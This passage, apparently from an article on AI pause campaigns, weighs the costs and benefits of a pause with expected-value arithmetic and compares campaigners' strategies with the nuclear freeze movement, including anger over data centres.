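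Campaigners can accept all of AI's benefits and still argue that the danger outweighs them. Suppose a two-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved 5 million lives a year (an invented figure), so that 10 million more people died. With 8 billion people at risk, the pause would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Irreplaceable quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. If the chance were exactly 10 per cent, the pause would only need to cut it by more than an eightieth, to below 9.875 per cent.

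Nobody can measure that chance, though, and AI lacks even the long record of crises and false alarms that informs arguments about nuclear risk. The same calculation counts against a one-sided pause if rivals carry on and the danger stays the same.

Campaigners may find it easier to draw public attention away from the promised benefits of AI than from those of the bomb. Taxes mostly hid the cost of missiles, but people can see a data centre being built nearby. Waging Nonviolence (2026) says that an AI data centre uses as much energy as 100,000 homes, and that the largest under construction will each use 20 times more. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* proposes turning anger over data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children into a movement that wins federal legislation by 2030.

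Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Gibbons compares that authority with the power of a few company heads to release models that others could use to cause great harm. People can like a chatbot and still object to its maker deciding alone whether to release such a model.

These arguments can bring in people who don't fear extinction and have no interest in China. The freeze also had a mixed coalition. According to Lovely, retired admirals joined radical pacifists, and trade unions joined people who wanted a balanced budget. But they all supported the same demand. Someone whose main complaint about AI is the electricity bill may be satisfied with a subsidy, or with moving the data centre to another county, where the company could then train its next model. Da Rui and Fournes avoid associating PauseAI with general hostility to AI for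 this sort of reason, since they want the movement to stay focused on catastrophic risk. That gives them a clearer demand, but they also have to persuade people of the danger that is hardest to see.
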